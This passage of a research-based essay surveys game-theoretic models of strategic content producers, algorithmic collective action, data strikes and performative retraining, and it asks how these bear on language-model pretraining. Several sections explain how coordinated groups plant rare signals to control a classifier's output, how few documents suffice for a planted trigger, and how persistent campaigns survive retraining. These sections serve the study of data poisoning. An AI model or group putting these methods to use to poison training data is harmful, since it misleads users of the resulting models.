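Dividing exposure in proportion does not guarantee stability. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, study a system that picks one author's item to show each user. They prove that no rule that always shows an item and treats authors fairly can guarantee a pure equilibrium. Fairness includes showing equally suitable items equally often and the most suitable item more often than the rest.

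The proof uses a situation like rock, paper, scissors. There are three possible items, and each suits one user well, another moderately and the third not at all. Whichever item one author offers, a rival can choose another that attracts more users. The flooding contest has an equilibrium under a proportional rule, but this cycle can still arise under such a rule because authors here choose what to publish, while producers in the contest choose only how much. Real producers choose both, so the contest's equilibrium may not hold in practice.

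Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz restore stability with a recommender that sometimes shows nothing. It sets each author's chance of appearing to the author's Shapley value, which is their average contribution to the user's satisfaction over all the orders in which the authors could have arrived. Suppose that one item would satisfy a user at a level of 0.6 and another at 0.9. The weaker item adds 0.6 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its chance of being shown is 0.3. The stronger item adds 0.9 if it arrives first and 0.3 if it arrives second, so its chance is 0.6. The recommender shows neither item with the remaining probability of 0.1. Under this rule, authors who keep making profitable changes always reach an equilibrium. A developer could also leave part of a subject's space in the corpus empty, but to follow this rule it would have to know how much each document contributes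 to the finished model.

The game-theoretic model closest to language models is in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, published in July 2026. It represents documents and answers as points in space. An AI system's answer is a weighted average of the documents it uses and its own prior knowledge. Publishers get more citation credit the closer their documents are to the answer, but their payoff falls as they move away from what they originally wanted to write. When a publisher moves its document closer to the answer, the answer can also shift. In the simulations, five publishers took turns making any change that raised their payoff.

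| How the system divides credit | What the researchers proved | What happened in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Closest document gets everything | There may be no pure equilibrium | Publishers rarely settled |
| Credit falls exponentially with distance (softmax) | Publishers may cycle forever | They always settled when the system used all the documents |
| Credit falls in a straight line with relative distance | Publishers always settle if the system uses all the documents | The same |

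The straight-line rule no longer guarantees stability if the system uses only the documents closest to the question, as most search-based assistants do. In most settings, users got more relevant answers and citations when the system gave everything to the closest document, even though publishers then kept changing their pages.

Pretraining resembles the stable case in that a model trains on every document in the corpus, not just the few closest to a question. The softmax version also extends an economic model of lobbying contests, so it is closely related to the flooding contest. But a developer cannot choose how training converts documents into influence the way a platform can choose a citation rule. Feedback from pretraining is also far slower. At about a year per round, ten rounds of changes would take a decade, and the developer would have changed its filters many times by then.

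### Whether producers specialise

Imitation makes texts more alike, but producers may do better by serving different audiences. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) examines when producers will specialize in this way. Each producer creates one item, such as a film or an article, and each user sees the item that suits them best. A producer earns 1 for every user it wins and pays a cost of ‖*p*‖*ᵝ*, where *p* is a list of the item's qualities, ‖*p*‖ is their overall size and *β* measures how steeply the cost rises.

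No pure equilibrium exists, since a producer tied with a rival could win the users by making its item very slightly better. The producers therefore randomise, and Jagadeesan and colleagues count them as specialising if their random choices include more than one type of item. For two equally large groups of users, and with size measured as ordinary distance, specialisation must occur when *β* exceeds

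*β** = 2/(1 − cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the two groups' tastes. If the groups want entirely different things, the angle is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. At 60 degrees it is 4, and if their tastes are identical it is infinite.

Suppose that racing cyclists and commuters want entirely different things from a page about pumps. A page worth 1 to one group costs 1, so two specialised pages cost 2. A single page worth 1 to both groups has a size of √2 and costs 2 to the power *β*/2. This equals 2 when *β* is 2 and 4 when *β* is 4, so above the threshold of *β* = 2, two specialised pages cost less than one page that serves both groups.

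Neither the number of producers nor an equal proportional fall in all costs affects the threshold, so cheap machine writing need not make pages more alike or more varied. Its effect depends on whether it makes it relatively easier to write one page that serves everybody.

Competition reduces producers' expected profit to zero if they all make the same type of item, but they can make a profit by specialising, because each then faces less competition for its audience. Similarly, in the flooding contest, ten rivals on one subject earn 100 each, while a lone producer on a subject with 25 existing documents earns 9,025. Gwern's advice to write about neglected subjects makes sense in both models.

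Each producer in the model can make only one item, which is unrealistic for the web. A firm that can publish a hundred pages can write one for every audience instead of choosing between them. Also, a single item wins each user in the model, whereas a language model's answer may draw on many pages at once. Nobody seems to have measured how steeply the cost of writing rises for web text, though the model's outcome depends on it.

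### Exaggerating to pull an estimate

Some producers care more about a particular value, such as the rating a model gives their pump, than about how much attention they get. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) studies sources that misreport numbers for this reason. Each source has a true value between 0 and 1, reports a number in the same range, and wants the fitted estimate for its own case to be as close as possible to its true value.

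In the simplest case, the estimate is the average of all the reports. Suppose one source's true value is 0.4 and another's is 0.5. If both are honest, the average is 0.45. The second source can raise its report to 0.6, which brings the average to 0.5. The first can respond with 0.2, which brings it down to 0.4. They continue until the first reports 0 and the second reports 1. The average is then 0.5, which is what the second source wants, and the first cannot go any lower, but the reports now reveal little about what either source believes.

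Hossain and Shah prove that this kind of game always has a pure equilibrium for a broad family of methods that includes ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Several sets of reports may be equilibria, but they all lead to the same estimate. A developer who knew the sources' true values could therefore predict the estimate that their exaggerated reports would produce.

Strategic reporting can make the estimate fit the true values much worse than honest reporting would. Hossain and Shah measure the loss by dividing the squared error in equilibrium by the smallest squared error possible with honest reports. When there is a single estimate for everyone, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of sources, even if only one of them is strategic. Suppose nine sources have a true value of 1 and the tenth has a true value of 0.9. The honest average is 0.99, with a total squared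 error of 0.009. By reporting 0, the tenth source can pull the average down to 0.9, which raises the error tenfold, to 0.09. The ratio overstates the damage, since the estimate has moved by only 0.09.

When the method fits a line through sources with different characteristics, the ratio of equilibrium error to honest error has no upper limit. In one example with four sources, two of them a small distance *ε* apart, the ratio is at least 1 + 1/*ε*², or 101 when *ε* is 0.1.

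A developer can make sources honest by switching to a strategyproof rule, under which no source gains by misreporting, but this may not make the estimate more accurate. Hossain and Shah prove that for each of their methods there is a strategyproof rule that gives the same estimate from honest reports as the original method gives from exaggerated ones. Other strategyproof rules, such as those based on medians, may be more or less accurate, so a developer has to compare their accuracy as well as their incentives.

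These proofs do not cover language models. A model trained to predict text learns how often claims appear instead of averaging them. If half the pages about a pump rate it 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, a well-trained model will tend to give both ratings about equally often and will rarely give the average, 6. Exaggeration should therefore help a producer less than it does in regression, and the number of pages should matter more. The theory fits better where a developer combines numbers from several sources, for example by averaging ratings of documents before deciding which to keep.

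### A developer who expects bias

A developer who knows that pump makers praise their own pumps can discount what they write. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) works out how much information still gets through when both sides understand this. One party has private data and sends the other, the learner, a report that costs nothing to send and that the learner cannot check. The learner then chooses a model. The analysis builds on economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory of communication between people with different interests.

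In the pump maker's case, the pump's quality *q* lies between 0 and 1, and before reading anything the developer considers every value equally likely. The developer wants the model's estimate to equal *q*, and the pump maker wants it to equal *q* + *b*, where *b* is a bias both of them know.

An exact report can't be trusted. If the developer took the number at face value, the pump maker would add *b*. If the developer then subtracted *b*, the pump maker would add 2*b*, and so on. But a rough report can still be credible. Suppose that the pump maker says only whether the quality is "low", meaning at most *t*, or "high". The developer's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. For the pump maker to tell the truth on both sides of the line, a maker whose pump is exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two reports. Its preferred estimate, *t* + *b*, must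 therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The line is above zero only if *b* is less than 1/4. Aryal and colleagues prove that with a larger bias, no other way of reporting conveys information either, and the developer does best to ignore the report. If *b* is 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the developer estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A smaller bias allows finer categories, up to three when *b* is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01. Even then, communication can fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which the developer ignores every report and the pump maker has no reason to make one informative.

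The developer can trust more of the report when it covers several attributes, because the two sides disagree only in the direction of the producer's bias, however many attributes there are. Suppose the pump maker wants the model to overrate its pump's durability and ease of use by the same amount. It gains nothing by misleading the developer about the difference between the two, so the developer can believe the statement that the pump is more durable than it is easy to use, while doubting both scores.

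Aryal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything outside the direction of its bias exactly and is vague only along that direction. This requires the two parts to be statistically independent. If pumps that are relatively durable also tend to be better overall, a claim about relative durability affects the developer's view of overall quality, and the pump maker again has a reason to lie. Under a different condition, where the developer's prior beliefs are spread equally in all directions around their average, the sender still conveys some information however large the bias is. For arbitrary prior beliefs, finding the sender's best report is NP-hard.

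They tested their method on four real datasets, including loan and census data, with two types of learner. In all eight combinations of dataset and learner, senders who used the method did better on average, across different levels of bias, than senders whose reports the learner ignored. The gains varied a lot, and in one combination senders who used the method did better in only half of the trials.

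The theory assumes a learner that knows the sender's bias and reasons about it. Ordinary pretraining has no step for doing this. A developer could add one by giving less weight to sellers' claims about their own products, or a model might learn from other text that such claims are unreliable. Both require some sign of who wrote the page. The direction of a pump maker's bias is easy to guess when it praises its pumps on its own website, but much harder to guess when the same praise appears on what looks like an independent review site.

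## Producers who act together

Producers who share an aim can coordinate, as the members of r/poison do, and together they may influence a model in ways that none of them could alone. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic collective action for cases where people agree on how to change the data they supply so that an algorithm trained on it behaves as they want. Most results concern classifiers rather than models that generate text.

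### A bound on the group's success

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) reverses the roles in strategic classification, so that people anticipate how a firm will learn from their data. For example, some freelancers might want a job platform's classifier to label them as software developers.

1. The group controls a share *α* of the training data.
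2. Each member changes an example (*x*, *y*) to (*g*(*x*), *y**). The function *g* adds an agreed signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and *y** is the label the group wants.
3. The firm trains a classifier *f* on the mixture of changed and ordinary data.
4. The group's success *S*(*α*) is the probability that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *y** for an ordinary example *x*. In other words, it is the chance that adding the signal to someone's résumé produces the label.

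Hardt and colleagues prove that

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) · Δ · *ξ* − *ε*/(1 − *ε*).

Here *ξ* is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. Δ is the largest lead any other label has over *y** among those examples, and is at most 1. The suboptimality *ε* measures how far the learner's classifier is from the best possible one. The table assumes a perfect learner (*ε* = 0) and the worst case for the group (Δ = 1).

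| Ordinary examples with the signal | Guaranteed success with 0.1% of the data | Guaranteed success with 1% | Share that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | None | None | 33% |

A small group can succeed with a rare signal because few ordinary examples contain it, so the group has few to outweigh. Its task is also easier if the label it wants is already popular. If 1 in 20 examples contain the signal and Δ is 0.1 instead of 1, a share of about 5% would guarantee 90% success. Smaller shares may also be enough, since the formula gives only a lower bound.

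If *ε* is 0.01, the last term lowers each guarantee by about one percentage point. The resulting guarantee looks too generous for very small groups, because a classifier could ignore a pattern in 0.1% of its data and still be within 1% of optimal by the paper's definition. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, which requires the group's lead over competing data to exceed *ε*/(1 − *ε*). Under that condition, a group with less than about 1% of the data would get no guarantee from this learner.

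A group that wants to change answers to ordinary questions can't rely on a rare phrase, because it can't make other people use that phrase in their questions. Suppose that 6,000 documents in a corpus recommend pump A and 4,000 recommend pump B. To make B the more common recommendation, its supporters must add more than 2,000 documents. If they cared only about questions containing a phrase that occurs in five of the existing documents, six new documents that contain the phrase and recommend B would be enough for a perfect learner. Real models need more examples (250 documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments). Supporters would also need fewer documents if the subject itself were rare. If only 50 documents compared the two pumps, 30 for A and 20 for B, then 11 more for B would put it ahead.

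### Experiments with résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to predict which of ten computing skills each résumé showed, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times under different conditions. When the group could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the prediction with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

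Groups that could not change labels had to alter more résumés. They added the signal only to résumés already labeled with the target skill, and succeeded after changing about 10% of those, or 1% to 5% of all the data, depending on the skill. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first. Giving some résumés random labels made the group more successful, as the theory predicts, because it weakened the patterns that competed with the signal. Training the model for longer also helped the group, so a developer can't count on better training to protect a model.

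The freelancers benefit because they put the signal in their own résumés, but a producer of web text usually wants to influence answers to other people's questions. An experiment on music recommendations comes closer to this. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to their own playlist to get it recommended to people outside the group. They trained a public version of a model used by the streaming service Deezer on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017. No actual fans or listeners took part.

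They measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists to which the group had added it. When the group added the song to 0.025% of the training playlists, amplification reached 25, about 40 times that of an average song equally common in the training data. The model still recommended the song for only about 0.6% of test playlists (25 × 0.025%).

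Coordination mattered a great deal. The most effective small groups placed the song next to rarely used ones, where there was little competing data. With 0.02% of the playlists, this gave an amplification of about 23, while random placement gave zero. With 0.2%, the figures were about 11 and 4. The method requires knowing which songs are rare, which groups could estimate from public data. Using stream counts from 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information.

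The recommendations remained about as useful as before. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of its recommendations. No particular artist lost much. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method.

According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), members of a group can pool their data to estimate which strategy will work, and larger groups make better estimates. Large platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, since the same percentage of their users is a larger group. Authors on the web can pool their pages too, but they seldom find out which ones a developer kept.

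### Several groups at once

Two groups can unintentionally undermine each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups of equal size. In the worst pairings, success fell to about 25%, from nearly 100% for a group acting alone.

Groups that used the same character for different labels interfered with each other. Two groups that used different characters for different labels also interfered with each other, because the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, treated the two characters as identical. Neither character occurred in the original résumés. With another pair of characters, which did occur in a few résumés, a second group sometimes helped the first. Groups that used different characters for the same label had little effect on each other.

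In a separate test on film ratings, two groups that each promoted their own films helped each other, as did two groups that each tried to demote films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the bound to any number of groups. For a perfect learner, it becomes

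*S*₁ ≥ 1 − *ξ*₁Δ₁(1 − *A*)/*α*₁ − *ωR*/*α*₁,

where *A* is the share of the data held by all the groups together and *R* is the share held by groups that want a different label from group 1. The overlap *ω* is the largest fraction of another group's examples that contain group 1's signal. Suppose that group 1 has 1% of the data and a signal so rare that the middle term is negligible. A rival with another 1% and an overlap of 10% lowers the guarantee from about 100% to 90%. A rival with 3% lowers it to 70%. If the rival uses exactly the same signal, no guarantee remains in either case.

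Battiloro and colleagues' 2026 framework also includes the support that groups give each other. Suppose four equal-sized groups together hold 4% of the data. If they all plant the same signal with the same label, they are as strong as a single group with 4%. If their signals don't overlap, each has only the strength of its own 1%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they cancel each other out and none has a guarantee. In simulations where four groups of similar size held 40% of the data, the average guarantee was 0.97 when they wanted the same label and near zero when they all wanted different ones.

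The 2026 framework also covers groups that want to remove an association instead of adding one. Removing one is harder because the group can't choose a rare signal and must outweigh all the ordinary data that supports the association. If this also holds for pretraining, a health agency would find it harder to correct a widely repeated mistake than to teach a model about a new medicine.

Members of one group can also work against each other by making mistakes. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had some members insert the wrong character in their résumés and choose a random label. In a group with 0.5% of the data, enough such mistakes reduced success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40%. Mistakes did much less harm when members inserted the wrong character but chose the right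 label.

The experiments leave out deduplication, which web authors can escape only by varying everything except the phrase or claim they want the model to learn.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. If *d* and *d′* are datasets that differ in a single record, a training method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*d*) is in *O*] ≤ *e^λ* Pr[*M*(*d′*) is in *O*] + *δ*

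for every set *O* of possible models. Smaller values of *λ* mean stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the developer caps the size of each example's contribution to every training step and then adds random noise.

Both measures also weaken a group's signal. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies a group that tries to move a model's parameters to a chosen target, and proves an upper limit on how far the parameters remain from that target after training. One part of the limit shrinks at every training step, faster for larger groups, and the other grows in proportion to the noise. In experiments on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank customer data, stronger privacy increased the share of the data that a group needed for near-perfect success.

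Privacy also makes the firm's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm could not shut out a large group this way without making its model uncompetitive. The group might want some privacy too, since a model that reveals more about its training data could expose the group's members.

The protection would probably be weaker against producers of web text, who can publish many documents. If the guarantee covers one document, the factor *e^λ* becomes *e^(kλ)* for *k* documents. With *λ* = 1, one document can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance *δ*. For 250 documents, the limit is too high to be useful. In the résumé and photograph experiments, Solanki and colleagues applied privacy only to fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining.

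### Who joins and who free-rides

People who would benefit from a group's success may still leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this problem in 1965, and Hardt and colleagues adapt his argument. Suppose that joining costs *c*, members of a group with share *α* get a benefit of *S*(*α*), and everyone else gets a fraction *γ* of that benefit. A self-interested person joins if *S*(*α*) − *c* > *γS*(*α*), or

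*S*(*α*) > *c*/(1 − *γ*).

If *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once success exceeds 0.4. With a signal found in 1 in 1,000 ordinary examples, a perfect learner and Δ = 1, the bound guarantees that level of success at a share of about 0.17%. Someone may have to cover the first members' costs until the group reaches that share, but beyond it everyone gains by joining and the group sustains itself. If outsiders get 80% of the benefit or more, nobody joins, because success would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

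For freelancers with a secret signal, *γ* is close to zero because only people who use the signal benefit. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calculates that if the platform's favourable decision is worth *β* and the signal is at most half as common in ordinary data as the group is, each member gains at least *β*/2 on average, before subtracting the cost of taking part.

When a group wants to change a language model's answers to ordinary questions, *γ* is close to 1. Anyone who shares the group's opinion benefits, whether or not they wrote anything. Free-riding is therefore worst where the group needs the most members. A government that pays for thousands of pages avoids this problem because it pays the whole cost and wants the result for itself. The game also leaves out motives such as anger and amusement, which presumably help forums like r/poison recruit.

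### Data strikes

A group can also withhold its data, which researchers call a data strike. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues treat strikes as one form of data leverage, the power people have over technology companies because the companies depend on their data. According to the summary of their work in *Performative Prediction*, this leverage grows as more people take part.

A group that produces enough of the data to plant a rare signal may still be far too small to strike effectively. If the producers of 0.1% of a corpus withdraw their text, the developer still has 99.9%. They have much leverage only if their text is hard to replace, for example because few others write about the subject. Even then, the developer may keep what it has already collected. A corpus like Olmo 3's came from old crawls, so a strike that began today would withhold only new text.

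The strikers give up influence on the model and perhaps some readers, but if they win better terms for everyone, authors who kept publishing benefit too. Producers with opposing interests can gain even if the strike fails. Suppose a pump maker wrote 100 of the 1,000 documents about pumps. If independent reviewers withdraw 600 of the others, the maker's share rises from 10% to 25%.

A hypothetical example shows why a threat to strike may not be credible. Ten sites cover a subject equally well, and the developer needs only one of them. If all ten withhold their text, the developer loses 100 and each site loses 2. If the threat were credible, the sites could demand almost 100 by threatening a strike in which they would lose only 20 in total. But if the developer refuses, each site would rather publish than lose 2, and the strike fails as soon as one does. A developer that foresees this will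 refuse the demand.

The threat to withhold text becomes credible if the sites would want to withhold it anyway, for example because people who get answers from the model stop visiting them. A binding agreement would also work if it covered all ten sites. If the same sites expect many disputes, each may accept a loss now to be taken seriously later. But pretraining feedback is slow, so the sites might have to bear that loss for a year or more before the developer noticed a worse model.

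### From classifiers to language models

None of these theorems covers generative pretraining, and none of the experiments pretrained a language model on web text. The classifier in the theory chooses the most likely label, so a group has no effect on the output until its label becomes the most likely, and then it determines the output completely. A language model learns probabilities, so if a group raises the share of documents that recommend its pump from 40% to 45%, the model may recommend that pump slightly more often, even though more documents still recommend another one. Small groups might therefore have some influence on ordinary answers, but even a majority would not have full control.

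The theory also assumes that the firm trains on whatever the group supplies. Language model developers curate their corpora, so a group's share *α* of the corpus could be much larger or smaller than its share of the web, and post-training may then weaken the group's influence. The bounds don't account for curation, post-training, or a developer who notices the group and responds.

Some of the results assume abilities that web authors lack. Hardt and colleagues prove that a group can steer a model trained in small steps towards almost any target if the group can see the model and choose new data at every step. Solanki and colleagues' theorem rests on the same assumption. Web authors can't do either when their pages sit in an archive for months before being used for training.

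The finding that rarity matters is the most likely to carry over to language models, because it would also explain Souly and colleagues' result. The playlist model also resembles a language model in that it learns from sequences to predict what comes next, and the fans influenced its output without controlling the playlists it was tested on. But a song placed next to rarely used ones has little competition, whereas a group that wants to change a model's output on a much-discussed subject competes with everyone who has written about it.

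## What repeated retraining does to strategic text

In the game so far, the developer trains on a corpus only once. Real developers keep training new models, and each model changes the web from which the next corpus comes. People paste its answers into articles, websites publish pages it wrote, and a producer who dislikes its output may publish more. Strategic text therefore reaches later models directly, from its authors, and indirectly, through the output of earlier models. In theory, retraining gradually removes the indirect part but not the direct one.

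### Stable models and optimal models

A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. The theory of such predictions began with *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Its main device is the distribution map, which takes a model θ to the distribution 𝒟(θ) of the data that follow its deployment. Let Risk(θ, 𝒟) be the average error of model θ on data from 𝒟.

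- A model θₛ is performatively stable if, among all models θ, it minimises Risk(θ, 𝒟(θₛ)). It is the best model for the data that it has itself brought about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, 𝒟(θ)). This compares each model on the data that the same model would bring about.

A simplified version of an example from the paper shows the difference. Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability *p*, and the prediction changes the true probability to 0.6 + 0.2*p*. If the first prediction is 0.5, retraining gives 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches the stable value of 0.75. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is about 0.83, with an error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable value. This prediction overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 0.77. Its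 error is still lower because it makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey with the same main title, calls this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". It also compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from a stable model give its developer no reason to change it, even if another model would do better.

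Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 in the coin example. If the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

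Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem gives no guarantee for language models, because the error of a large neural network does not have the required curvature.

### Retraining a quality filter

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. The distribution map replaces each original page with the version its author would write in response to the filter, but keeps the original page's quality. The best filter for a developer who moves first is then the performative optimum. A developer who instead keeps retraining on the rewritten pages moves toward a stable filter, which may be worse.

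In the earlier worked example, the developer wants pages with a true score of at least 0.5, authors will raise their scores by up to 0.25, and a threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developer starts with a threshold of 0.5 and adjusts it after checking the quality of the pages that arrive. Authors whose pages have true scores between 0.25 and 0.5 all raise their scores to exactly 0.5, so the developer finds a cluster of bad pages there and moves the threshold just above it. Authors then raise their scores to the new threshold, and it creeps up as the cycle repeats.

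With the threshold at 0.625, the cluster consists of pages with true scores from 0.375 to 0.625, and half of them are good. Raising the threshold slightly would remove as many good pages as bad ones, so retraining stops. The filter still wrongly admits an eighth of all pages, and the developer cannot tell from its data that a threshold of 0.75 would do better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining ends near the best filter when the error changes smoothly and authors respond weakly, but a yes-or-no cutoff does not meet those conditions.

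### Stable signals

A model's influence on its data may be too strong for the 2020 theorem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case with the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Let *q* be the part of the watch time that depends only on the video, which Hardt calls the stable signal. If *f* is the current prediction and *b* the strength of the feedback, the average watch time is *q* + *bf*. Retraining then gives

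*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*q* + *bf*ₜ)/(1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty on large predictions, a form of regularisation. The predictions converge if |*b*| < 1 + δ, and they settle at *q*/(1 + δ − *b*).

Suppose *q* is 1 minute for one video and 2 minutes for another, and *b* is 1.5. Without a penalty, the predictions grow forever. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at 2 and 4 minutes. The actual watch times are 4 and 8 minutes, so the predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly. Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here it damps the feedback. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the right ranking, however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first prediction is exactly the opposite of the signal.

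The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. With no penalty, a video with *q* = 1 and *b* = 0.9 settles at 10 minutes, and one with *q* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 settles at 4 minutes. By analogy, a claim that people readily repeat could end up more prominent than a better-supported one.

A developer who knew the feedback could calculate the stable value without waiting for convergence. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback. If the predictions for a video are 0, 1 and 1.9, each change is 0.9 times the previous one, so the stable value must be 10. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant between rounds, which is unlikely on the web.

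### Fresh text and model output

In Hardt's version for language models, each corpus mixes fresh text with the latest model's output, which makes up a share λ. Let *P** be the probabilities of the next token in the fresh text and *P*ₜ the probabilities in the model after *t* rounds. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model reproduces the probabilities in its corpus, so

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*P** + λ*P*ₜ, and therefore *P*ₜ − *P** = λᵗ(*P*₀ − *P**).

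Each round multiplies the difference from the fresh text by λ. If λ is 0.9, about 12% of the original difference remains after 20 rounds. The difference still disappears eventually if the fresh share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. Fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of it, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half.

The true value of λ is unknown. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry study of 900,000 English pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. The share of text that is AI-generated must be lower, since many of those pages presumably also contain human writing.

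The standard theory of performative prediction, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, assumes that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. But developers keep old crawls (Olmo 3 drew on 104 of them), so real corpora retain the effects of earlier models. Hardt therefore also analyses a pool that gains *r* units of fresh text and *g* units of model output each round and never loses any. The error after *t* rounds is then roughly proportional to *t* to the power −*r*/(*r* + *g*), which is a far slower decline. The table shows how much of the original error remains after 20 rounds if the first pool is as large as each later addition.

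| Fresh share of each round's text | Only fresh text and the latest model's output | All old text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 24% |
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 1% | 82% | 97% |

With a fresh share of 10%, a developer who kept everything would need about two billion rounds to reduce the error to 12%, because each batch of fresh text makes up a smaller part of the pool than the last.

### Manipulation that survives retraining

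Hardt describes the fresh component as high-quality real data, but the proof requires only that it not depend on the model. Much strategic text meets that condition. The Pravda network, for example, may publish much the same articles regardless of what the latest chatbot outputs. This suggests, although it is not one of Hardt's results, that retraining removes the influence of a model's own past outputs but preserves persistent manipulation.

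Suppose a pump maker publishes enough that 5% of the fresh text about pumps in every round repeats a false claim about its product. After an early burst of publishing, the first model repeats the claim in 30% of its answers. If λ is 0.9, that rate falls to about 8% after 20 rounds, then approaches 5% without ever falling below it.

Model output in the corpus does slow changes in influence. At λ = 0.9, a new campaign gets only a tenth of its eventual influence in the first round. If the pump maker later takes its pages down, half of its influence remains after about seven rounds. When model output makes up a large share of the corpus, whoever published first therefore has an advantage, though not a permanent one. A page that stays online can appear in every new crawl, so it counts as fresh text and its influence need not fade.

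Training on earlier models' output would do little to reinforce a planted trigger like the one Souly and colleagues tested, because a model's ordinary output rarely contains the trigger phrase. Such an attack would depend almost entirely on the original documents.

### Producers who respond to the model

Some producers adjust to what the model already outputs. A client that pays for "sentiment movement" may stop paying once the answers have moved far enough. In the following invented example, *p* is the rate at which the current model repeats a claim, and the strategic share of the fresh text is *k*(1 − *p*). Producers therefore publish most when the model never repeats the claim and stop when it always does. If the next model repeats the claim as often as its corpus does,

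*p*ₜ₊₁ = λ*p*ₜ + (1 − λ)*k*(1 − *p*ₜ).

The rate stops changing when *p* = *k*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, the model ends up repeating the claim one third of the time, whatever the value of λ. A curation rule that halved *k* would lower that rate to one fifth rather than one sixth, because producers would publish more to compensate.

Each round multiplies the distance from this equilibrium by λ − (1 − λ)*k*. The process converges if that number lies between −1 and 1, which means that

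*k* < (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

Since the strategic share cannot exceed 100%, *k* is at most 1, and the condition fails only if *k* = 1 and λ = 0. The model then alternates between never and always repeating the claim. With *k* = 0.5 and no model output in the corpus, a repetition rate that starts at zero goes to 50%, 25%, 37.5% and so on. With λ = 0.9, it rises steadily to 5%, 9% and 13%, and reaches 32% after 20 rounds.

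Producers might react more sharply than this around a target, for example by flooding the web whenever the rate falls slightly below 30%. Near the equilibrium, *k* is then how many points the strategic share falls when *p* rises by one point, and it can exceed 1. If *k* were 2, the equilibrium would be unstable with entirely fresh corpora but stable if half of each corpus were model output, because model output makes each new model resemble the last.

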